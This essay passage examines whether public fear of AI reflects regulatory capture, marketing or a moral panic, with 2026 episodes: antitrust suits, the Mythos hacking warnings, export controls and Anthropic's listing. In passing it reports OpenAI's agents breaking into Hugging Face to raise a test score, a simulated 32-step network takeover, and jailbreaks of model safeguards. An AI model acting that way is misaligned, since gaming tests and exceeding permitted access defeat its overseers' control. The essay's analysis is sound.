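A critic can still argue more narrowly that SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which was already publishing a safety framework and test results when it endorsed the bill, and made Anthropic's practices compulsory for others. Yandle would tell us to look for this kind of detail. But the competitors that had to change were companies such as Meta and xAI, which can afford lawyers, not the start-ups on whose behalf Sacks complained.

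Sacks and Ng have a stronger argument about the number of laws. Each state could pass its own statute, and a small company would struggle to follow all fifty even if each was mild. Ng supports a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic also said he would prefer a single federal standard, and that the company backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. Both sides therefore want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but they disagree about whether a state should wait for Congress.

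SB 53 could also become stricter. It requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, and a later legislature could lower the thresholds. If Anthropic supported extending the costly duties to companies with, say, $20 million in revenue, the charge of regulatory capture would be much more plausible.

OpenAI provides the best example of an AI company asking for the kind of rule Stigler described. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing directly controls entry to a market, although Altman also told the senators not to burden smaller companies. Congress never created the agency, and two years later Altman told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI didn't keep campaigning for licences, perhaps because its interests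 or beliefs had changed, or just because the government had.

### The request to slow down together

A more serious version of the charge appeared in September 2026, when the leading companies began asking for permission to cooperate. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Senators had meanwhile tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

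AI companies sought a "broad exemption" from antitrust law that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who complained that Washington lacked real leadership, also criticized the request, calling it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

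The exemption could be worth a lot to AI companies if it let them agree on how fast models improve. They spend enormous sums trying to outdo one another, and such an agreement would let them all spend less while still charging for subscriptions. A narrower exemption that only let them share dangerous test results would do little for profits.

But a private truce would give the leading companies little protection from competitors. Companies that stayed out of it, including Chinese developers of open models, could use the time to catch up. To profit for long, the leaders would need a government to hold the outsiders back. Critics can therefore check whether the limits the companies propose would restrict new entrants at a level the leaders have already passed.

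Ferguson's inference is also weaker than it sounds, because a company that expects Congress to take years to pass a safety law could sincerely want both the law and an exemption that lets companies cooperate until it passes. Ferguson's objection applies better to a company that prefers the exemption to the law because the industry could then choose its own limits.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four consumers who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals within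 hours. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers would get less for their money if the products improved more slowly than they would have under competition.

The complaint in Buist v. Anthropic says that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement "in public", and it contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They use his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The suit also cites the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Huamani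 (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

To win under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, the plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Similar behaviour isn't enough, because competitors often reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court therefore held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The three executives who praised a rival's essay may simply have agreed with it. Lehane's statement helps the plaintiffs more, because it confirms that three of the companies were talking, but they could have been discussing security tests or how to report accidents. The plaintiffs must also show that the agreement harmed them, which may be difficult because they filed the suit only six days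 after the essay appeared.

If the plaintiffs prove that the companies agreed to slow down, the companies may not be able to defend the agreement by citing the danger. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a trade body had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a group of competitors may not decide for the public that competition itself is harmful. One of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as an obstacle to weighing safety against competition. Another recalled industries that had set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Most of the specialists opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued in *4 Paths To AI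 Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

The suit alleges that the companies agreed among themselves to slow down instead of waiting for a law. Stan notes that the complaint does not claim the fear of AI is fake, and the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may lobby for regulation. US law generally protects joint lobbying even when the aim is to hurt a competitor, so the capture Stigler described is mostly legal. By early December, less than three months after the filing, no court had ruled on the merits.

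### Fear as advertising

The marketing accusation is older than the current companies' warnings and has come more often from the left. The argument is that when a company announces that its product could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, reporters repeat the claim for free. Customers infer that a system able to break into a bank can also handle office work, and investors infer that whoever controls it will earn a fortune. The company also looks responsible for having spoken up. It has less reason than ordinary advertisers to worry that somebody will check its claims, because a prediction about the end of the world is hard to check in advance.

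In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated account of its own powers and adds only that those powers are frightening. He was referring to academics and film-makers who had believed social media companies' claims that they could control people's behaviour. He complained that such critics do the companies' publicity work without being asked, which requires no plan by the companies.

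The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise AI will save us and people who predict it will doom us exaggerate in the same way, since both present the technology as immensely powerful and its arrival as inevitable. They say this distracts the public from harms already happening, such as surveillance and the loss of decent work. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had made a similar argument soon after the 2023 pause letter. It pointed out that warnings of an apocalypse kept Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried in the news as visionaries, but allowed that both men "might actually believe it".

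Bender and Hanna's argument depends on AI's powers being exaggerated. If a product really is capable of the harm its maker warns about, the warning may be good advertising, but it isn't a con. Anthropic's claims about hacking are a good test of the argument because outsiders can check them.

### The Mythos warnings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to sell the model to the general public and gave access to selected companies so they could repair their software first. Sacks complained again that Anthropic had a history of scare tactics, but said people had to take this threat seriously.

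The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the preview that month. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This shows that Anthropic had not made up the model's ability, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company, because no one was defending the simulated network.

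The best evidence for exaggeration came from Aisle, a security company. Aisle showed small, cheap models the code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and several of the models recognised the problem. Anthropic's model was therefore less exceptional than the announcement suggested, at least at recognising a flaw. But Aisle had already isolated the relevant code, and finding those few lines among millions is much of the work. Aisle also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells its own AI tools for finding flaws.

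The warnings about hacking were roughly accurate, and OpenAI's agents demonstrated this more vividly in July when they broke into Hugging Face. This weakens the accusation that the companies frighten people with imaginary abilities, but it doesn't confirm the larger claim that AI may escape control altogether. A company could also use a well-tested warning about hacking to make an untested one about extinction sound more credible.

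### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's warnings may have helped to drive customers away for part of June, which good advertising should not do. The company had just released Fable 5 widely. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to say that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. The government acted the following night. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could use the models. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. In Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), the Associated Press called the controls the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

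The two sides disagreed about why it happened. In Axios's *They screwed us*, officials said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, released the model anyway and then dismissed their concerns. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. The White House also had an earlier grievance. It said Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The same source said Anthropic had withdrawn that access without any threat of controls. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, the government didn't publish its order, so outsiders must rely largely on these competing accounts.

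The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, the Washington Examiner reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Jassy's call was the immediate trigger, and personal friction seems to have made things worse, but Anthropic's own warnings may also have contributed. Axios reported that the company had been "spooking" the administration with accounts of its model's hacking ability. Officials who had heard for two months that a model was dangerous were presumably quicker to act on a report that its safeguards could fail. If so, the warnings helped cost the company more than two weeks of sales of its best products, on top of the business it gave up by holding Mythos back in April.

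Critics can also cite this episode, because Anthropic published a blog post dismissing Amazon's report when the report threatened Anthropic's sales. This is much like what the marketing theory predicts, which is that a company will stress the danger when that brings attention and play it down when that brings regulators. The behaviour also has an innocent explanation, because a model can be very good at hacking even if one particular way around its safeguards is minor. Outsiders would need the details of Amazon's report to tell which explanation is right.

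Anthropic may not have foreseen its losses in June, so they reveal little about its motives in April. Its later conduct is more informative. By September, the company knew that talk of danger could provoke the government into shutting off its products. Amodei, who denies that the warnings are marketing, still published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down while the company was preparing to sell shares.

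### The stock market listing

Anthropic filed confidential draft papers for that sale in June, the same month its models went offline, according to a press release carried by Eagle Country. It went public on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's post. The Associated Press reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

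Those numbers at least refute the idea that warnings of catastrophe ruin a company. Investors put a record sum into Anthropic's shares even though its chief executive had called for slower progress and some of its own researchers had said AI might kill everyone. Anyone who counts the June shutdown as proof that its candour hurts the company also has to count the listing, which was far larger.

It is harder to say whether the fear raised the price. Investors were also buying a company with some of the strongest models in the world and rapidly growing sales, and they might have paid as much, or more, if its leaders had never mentioned extinction. One day's trading offers weak evidence that they would have. Stocks dipped on 14 September after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, when the marketing theory would have predicted a rise.

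Investors may well react differently to different warnings. A warning that a new model can find thousands of software flaws also describes something a customer might pay for, while a call to slow the industry down implies lower growth. The marketing theory therefore fits the Mythos announcement much better than it fits Amodei's essay, although critics tend to cite them together. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so critics can now see whether they rise or fall when the company issues its next warning.

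## The case that this is a moral panic like earlier ones

The partisan and commercial accusations are true only if someone gains from the fear and helps to spread it. A moral panic can occur without such a person, so no grant record or leaked memo could prove or refute the accusation that fear of AI is one.

### How the theory works

Young people who called themselves Mods and Rockers scuffled in Clacton, a small English seaside resort, over the Easter weekend of 1964. They broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and the national press reported 97 arrests and a day of terror. *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen, studies this episode and the ones that followed. Cohen found that the damage was modest and the reaction made things worse. Police turned out in force on later holiday weekends, reporters came expecting a riot, and the publicity drew bigger crowds.

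*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) summarises the general sequence Cohen described. A minor incident attracts sensational coverage. Public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and governments respond with punishments or laws that often outlast the fear. Cohen called those blamed "folk devils". In a later edition he stressed that a panic can form around a real problem.

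This description could fit almost any public worry. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda narrowed it in *Moral Panics* (1994) with five criteria. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news, lists them as concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. People must be measurably more worried than before, and hostile to a group they hold responsible. A substantial part of society, though not necessarily a majority, must agree that the threat is real. The worry must exceed the actual harm, and come and go quickly.

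Goode and Ben-Yehuda also distinguished three accounts of who starts a panic. In the grassroots model, the fear begins with the public, and politicians and the press pick it up. In the elite-engineered model, powerful people create the fear to distract from a problem that threatens them, which is how Stuart Hall and his colleagues had explained Britain's alarm over mugging in the 1970s. The interest-group model gives the main role to campaigners, professionals and journalists, who may gain money or status from a cause they wholly believe in. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that panics usually need both a worried public and organised groups that direct that worry.

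*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle of panic about new technology. People become worried about a new technology. Politicians win attention by taking up the worry, then hand the problem to scientists. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. Before they can agree on an answer, another technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead. One of Orben's examples is the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films.

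*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds the same pattern in earlier alarm over magazines and popular novels. Unfamiliarity may be part of the cause. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts young people.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, explains how such a fear can reinforce itself. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example, and each news report makes an example easier to recall. Some then take other people's worry as evidence and start to worry too. Others have doubts but keep quiet, because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who set off this process deliberately "availability entrepreneurs", but allow that their campaigns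 can do good if the danger deserved more attention.

The Coxon episode fits the claim that people treat others' worry as evidence, since readers became alarmed at how many insiders agreed with him. If those insiders had all learned the same arguments from one another, their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. The episode is a weaker fit for the claim that doubters stay silent, because the president, the Pentagon's technology chief and many newspaper columnists said loudly that the fear was overblown.

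### The critics who apply it to AI

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose map of AI safety organisations David Sacks relied on, has been arguing the longest that fear of AI is a panic. In her April 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she distinguished executives such as Sam Altman, who in her view use fear to sell a product, from campaigners who sell the fear itself, which she called "Panic-as-a-Business".

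According to Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the first stories about ChatGPT covered copyright and cheating. The tone changed in February 2023, when the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. News outlets then competed to produce the most frightening headline, and by June *Time* had put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. This looks a lot like a self-reinforcing cascade, although OpenAI also released GPT-4, a much stronger model than its predecessor, during those months.

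Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) later turned the idea into a checklist in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. Its signs of a technopanic include quasi-religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the costs of those controls. They concede that calling something a technopanic doesn't make the technology harmless. The checklist is mostly about style. Someone who was right about a technology that could kill everyone would probably sound apocalyptic and demand sweeping controls, so only the silence about costs is much of a fault in itself.

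Weiss-Blatt has better evidence in the limits that advocates once proposed. Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone* reports that the Center for AI Safety wanted to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. That would have covered Llama 2, a Meta model that now looks harmless. According to Weiss-Blatt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), Stop AI, a small protest group in California, had gone further and said on its first website that any model above that limit risked doom. Dozens of models have since exceeded 100 times that limit. A proposed limit isn't always a prediction, because a regulator may set one low to be safe, but Stop AI's claim was a prediction, and it was wrong.

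Other critics use the term more loosely. Hammer compares the alarm to the Salem witch trials and calls it "digital COVID". He compares the Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity with a December 2025 poll on data centres as evidence of a "sea change in less than a year". The polls covered different topics, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis is more interested in why people believe such warnings. He thinks the public learned from nuclear weapons to expect catastrophe from science, that failures such as the 2008 financial crisis destroyed faith in democracies' ability to manage change, and that the internet gave rumours a giant audience. These explanations are plausible, but Lewis offers them instead of an argument that the warnings are false, writing that "the question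 is not whether they are right, since they are not".

Luccioni and LaCroix reach a similar conclusion from the left. They call fear of AI an inverted panic, because the people raising the alarm include the heads of the companies selling the product, and because the supposed villain is an imaginary superintelligence rather than a marginalised group. Like Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, they argue that the fear distracts from present harms, and they add that it lets companies avoid some of the blame. In their view, calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" after the Hugging Face break-in made an ordinary corporate security failure look like something the agents chose to do.

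These critics disagree about who started the panic. Weiss-Blatt calls it top-down and blames campaigners and their donors, which is closest to the interest-group model. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that elites engineered it, but this fits poorly with September 2026, when elites were openly fighting one another and the president was calling the danger a hoax. Local opposition to data centres looks more like a grassroots movement.

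A critic can also accept the worry but dislike how people expressed it. In *Some of All Fears*, the writer Andrew Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but described ten days of public conversation after Coxon's post as "absurd and irresponsible".

### Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility

Anyone can measure four of the five criteria without deciding whether AI is dangerous.

*Concern* is the easiest criterion to establish, and by 2026 it was clearly high. Both polls and government actions can measure it. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand temporarily halted data centre construction. These decisions are good evidence of concern about electricity, water and land, but little evidence of fear of extinction. A critic who combines the two concerns will find a much bigger panic than either one alone.

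*Hostility* has grown too. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after reports that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to harm OpenAI employees. Weiss-Blatt recounts that the group had expelled him and warned the police. Protesters threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, and vandals painted "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

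In most panics, Orben notes, people worry about a group with little power, such as children or immigrants, and the critics seem immune to the harm they describe. But the folk devils in the fear of AI include some of the richest companies in the world, and the people warning of extinction think it would kill them too. The attack on Mila was even more unusual because Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known people warning about AI.

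That confusion also affects *consensus*. Hammer reports that majorities in both parties think AI could bring about the apocalypse, which easily meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's standard. But people can agree that "AI" is a threat while meaning different things by it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the word covers methods, products, buildings and machines that don't exist yet, and that people slide from one meaning to another without noticing. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause is an example of misleading agreement. By Weiss-Blatt's account, many of its signers didn't believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other problems.

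*Volatility* is harder to judge while the episode is still under way. At the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt reported that the panic had peaked and then fallen, and she saw Trump's return to office as a further shift against the doomsayers. Less than two years later, the alarm came back much louder. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for panics that return, so this could still be a moral panic. But it fits Orben's cycle poorly, because in that cycle people move on to a newer technology, and here they became more frightened of the same one.

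Some fears about AI may well fade, as fears of earlier technologies did. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, points to "privacy panic cycles" over technologies from early portable cameras to drones, which subsided as people got used to the technology. Worry about AI companions or cheating at school could follow the same course. But while people got used to cameras by living with them, living with a chatbot tells them much less about a future system that might be able to deceive its makers. The researchers who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter are familiar with AI and are still worried.

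Even if fear of AI fully met these four criteria, the main question would remain open. In the spring of 2020, people suddenly became very worried about a virus that really was dangerous, widely agreed that it was serious, and often grew hostile to those they blamed for spreading it.

### Disproportion

The accusation therefore depends on the fifth criterion, that the reaction is disproportionate to the threat. To show this, a critic needs an estimate of the threat that doesn't come from the people who are panicking or from those annoyed by them.

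P. A. J. Waddington criticized Hall's study of mugging in a 1986 article, *Mugging as a Moral Panic: A Question of Proportion*. Hall and his colleagues had argued that robbery was growing no faster in the early 1970s than before, so the sudden alarm couldn't be a response to crime. Waddington replied that people may have good reason to worry more about a crime that keeps rising. He complained that the theory had no standard for how much worry was appropriate. Without one, he thought, "moral panic" was a term of abuse for concerns the sociologist didn't share.

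Goode and Ben-Yehuda tried to set a standard by treating a reaction as disproportionate if people exaggerated or invented the figures, if a comparable or worse harm got much less attention, or if attention rose while the harm did not. American alarm over drugs fits the last criterion. In a New York Times and CBS News poll in September 1989, 64% of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem, though surveys had shown drug use falling for years.

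Applied to AI, this last test gives the critics a good case about the jump in attention in September 2026 but a weak one about the rise in concern since 2023. Nothing about AI became more dangerous between 7 and 9 September 2026, and Coxon revealed no new capability, so the jump in attention that week was out of proportion to any change in the threat. Between 2023 and 2026, however, AI systems went from writing essays to breaking into companies, and one would expect sensible people to become more concerned over that period.

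The other tests work badly for a harm that hasn't happened. A researcher can check newspaper figures on drug deaths against death certificates, but has no such record for checking a claim that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Comparing AI with other harms has the same problem. AI has so far killed far fewer people than traffic or malaria, but nobody in the extinction debate disputes that.

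Whether the public reaction is excessive also depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is. If AI has a one in 100 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and governments have done far too little about it. At one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, which would not justify the time the Senate has spent on it. The public reaction is the same in both cases. Lewis and Hammer call it excessive because they already believe that the chance is tiny. They may be right, but to show it they would need evidence about AI, not just a theory of how fear spreads.

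### The argument from past false alarms

Critics can estimate the danger without studying AI by looking at how earlier warnings turned out. If nearly all predictions of catastrophe have failed, the next one will probably fail too.

Hanson lists *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 bestseller in which Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation, along with acid rain, nuclear winter, global warming, the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, and Covid-19. Lewis's examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, claims that the Earth couldn't support four billion people (it now has eight billion), peak oil, and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, the conservative writer David Strom (2026) includes the fear that the year 2000 bug would make computers fail because old programs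 stored years as two digits.

The famine predictions are the critics' strongest example. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s, but harvests grew faster than the population. He was a respected scientist with a simple argument and a large audience, so his mistake shows that eminent people can be badly wrong about catastrophe.

Other items on the lists are weaker. Hanson concedes that Covid killed more than a million Americans and that #MeToo began with legitimate accusations, so in both cases he is complaining about an overreaction to something real rather than a false alarm. Lewis counts the 2019 pandemic warning as a failure because Covid killed seven million people over three years, but that figure includes only recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning was a fairly good prediction,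 since a catastrophic pandemic arrived a year later and the predicted death toll was too high by a factor of perhaps two.

The table takes the forecasts from these lists and adds ozone depletion, which the critics leave out.

| Warning | Did the catastrophe come? | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass famine in the 1970s | No | Much smaller than predicted |
| Peak oil | No | No sign of it so far |
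| Acid rain | No | Yes, though the loudest warnings overstated it |
| Nuclear war | No | Yes |
| Global warming | Not so far | Yes |
| A pandemic that kills tens of millions | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes |
| The year 2000 bug | No | Disputed |
| Ozone depletion | No | Yes |

According to the middle column, one warning in eight came true, though Lewis would say none did. According to the last column, at least five in eight were about something real. Neither figure is a reliable base rate, because eight cases are far too few and people who write about false alarms tend to remember false alarms. Someone who started with asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco would get a very different answer.

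In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined a larger sample of 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms about health or the environment. They judged that only four were in fact false alarms. The true share is probably higher, because they classed some of the other cases as undecided and the agency favours precaution. Even so, their result suggests that people are too quick to dismiss warnings as false alarms.

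The comparison also depends on which earlier warnings the fear of AI resembles. Fears that a new medium would corrupt children have repeatedly proved wrong, and if worry about AI is like the worry about radio dramas and comic books, it will probably prove wrong too. Orben herself puts little weight on this kind of inference, because she thinks the past is often too different from the future to predict what a new technology will do. Warnings from scientists about a physical hazard they study have a better record. Lewis accepts that nuclear weapons posed an existential risk, and some of the first people to warn about them were physicists who had helped to build the bomb.

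Every forecast of human extinction so far has been wrong, but this is weaker evidence against new forecasts than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. This reasoning doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes such as famine, where survivors could have recorded a correct prediction.

### Disasters that people say they prevented

Advocates reply that some warnings look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments agreed two years later to phase the chemicals out, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Acid rain declined for a similar reason. American power stations have cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide by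 more than 90% since 1990, largely because the law required it.

Critics answer that anyone can claim to have prevented a disaster. If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible follows, advocates will say the slowdown worked and sceptics will say there was never anything to prevent, and the outcome will be consistent with both claims.

The argument that a predicted disaster didn't happen because people acted on the warning is stronger in some cases than in others. For ozone, scientists had a tested chemical mechanism and a hole they could measure before the Montreal Protocol took effect. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. This result comes from a model, but it is much better evidence that the treaty worked than the mere fact that the disaster didn't happen.

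The year 2000 bug is harder to classify as a panic. American companies and agencies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Sceptics point out that Italy and other countries that prepared late and spent much less also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old computers and used software that suppliers had already fixed. The bug was real. In Sheffield, it made a hospital computer miscalculate women's ages, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. It is much more doubtful that the bug could have caused a general collapse.

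Nuclear war is the hardest case, and both sides use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) quotes the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who wrongly declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Hanson treats the fear of the early 1980s as a manufactured epidemic, and notes that Ronald Reagan, its supposed villain, went on to sign a missile treaty. But Reagan had watched *The Day After*, the television film about a nuclear attack that Hanson blames for spreading the fear, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Nobody can say how much his reaction contributed to the treaty. Mueller approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, but a society usually needs to be worried before it decides.

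Mueller's sharpest complaint is that today's alarmists have protected themselves from the embarrassment Morgenthau suffered. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can say in 2036 that they were "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would prove little. If a reader in 2026 thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero, ten uneventful years should lower their confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%. Survival would be stronger evidence against a long series of such forecasts. If 20 independent disasters each really had a 10% chance of happening, there would be only about a 12% chance that none of them did.

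An advocate who wants to be held accountable before 2036 has to make smaller predictions about the nearer future. Some have done so, with mixed results. Stop AI's computing threshold failed, but Anthropic's claim that its model could find and exploit serious software flaws held up when the British government tested it.

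## The reply of the people accused

The people accused of manufacturing fear defend themselves in different ways. Anthropic's executives deny that their warnings are a business strategy, while many advocates outside the company suspect that some of those warnings are. Both groups can point out that the fear is much older than the companies or the 2026 election.

### From Turing to Amodei

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, imagined machines that would learn from experience, as a schoolchild does. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a possibility Samuel Butler had raised in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Turing didn't sound frightened. He expected opposition from intellectuals worried about their jobs, and compared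 it to the intolerance Galileo had faced.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener came much closer to the modern argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He noted that after 10 to 20 hours of training, draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them. He warned that a machine that works faster than people can follow may do damage before anyone knows to switch it off, and that it will pursue the goal it has even if its owner meant something else. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that is told to maximise output and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that go unsold. He also imagined a military machine that wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

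Advocates now call this problem misalignment. A small example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better test score. Wiener also complained that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers" because they assumed a machine could never do anything its makers hadn't put into it.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of recursive self-improvement. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. His paper opens with the line (quoted in organism.earth's collection): "The survival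 of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But in a 1998 note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from keeping control.

This history shows that neither AI companies nor Democrats invented the fear, but few critics claim they did. Stone and Lyman complain about how politicians used the fear, and quoting Turing does not answer that complaint.

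The blogger Scott Alexander makes a better historical argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). In October 2013, Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that it could destroy humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei had no job in technology. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get the competing organisations to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body similar to NATO.

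Amodei wanted rival laboratories to cooperate in 2017, four years before he had a company of his own to protect. That matters because critics called the companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". However, he already worked for one of the leading laboratories in 2017, and an idea sincerely held then could still be worth a lot of money in 2026.

Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no ties to a company. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted the field to prioritize safety research more. As with the 2022 survey, the percentages are a poor guide to the actual odds, but they are good evidence against the claim that only people paid by AI companies are worried.

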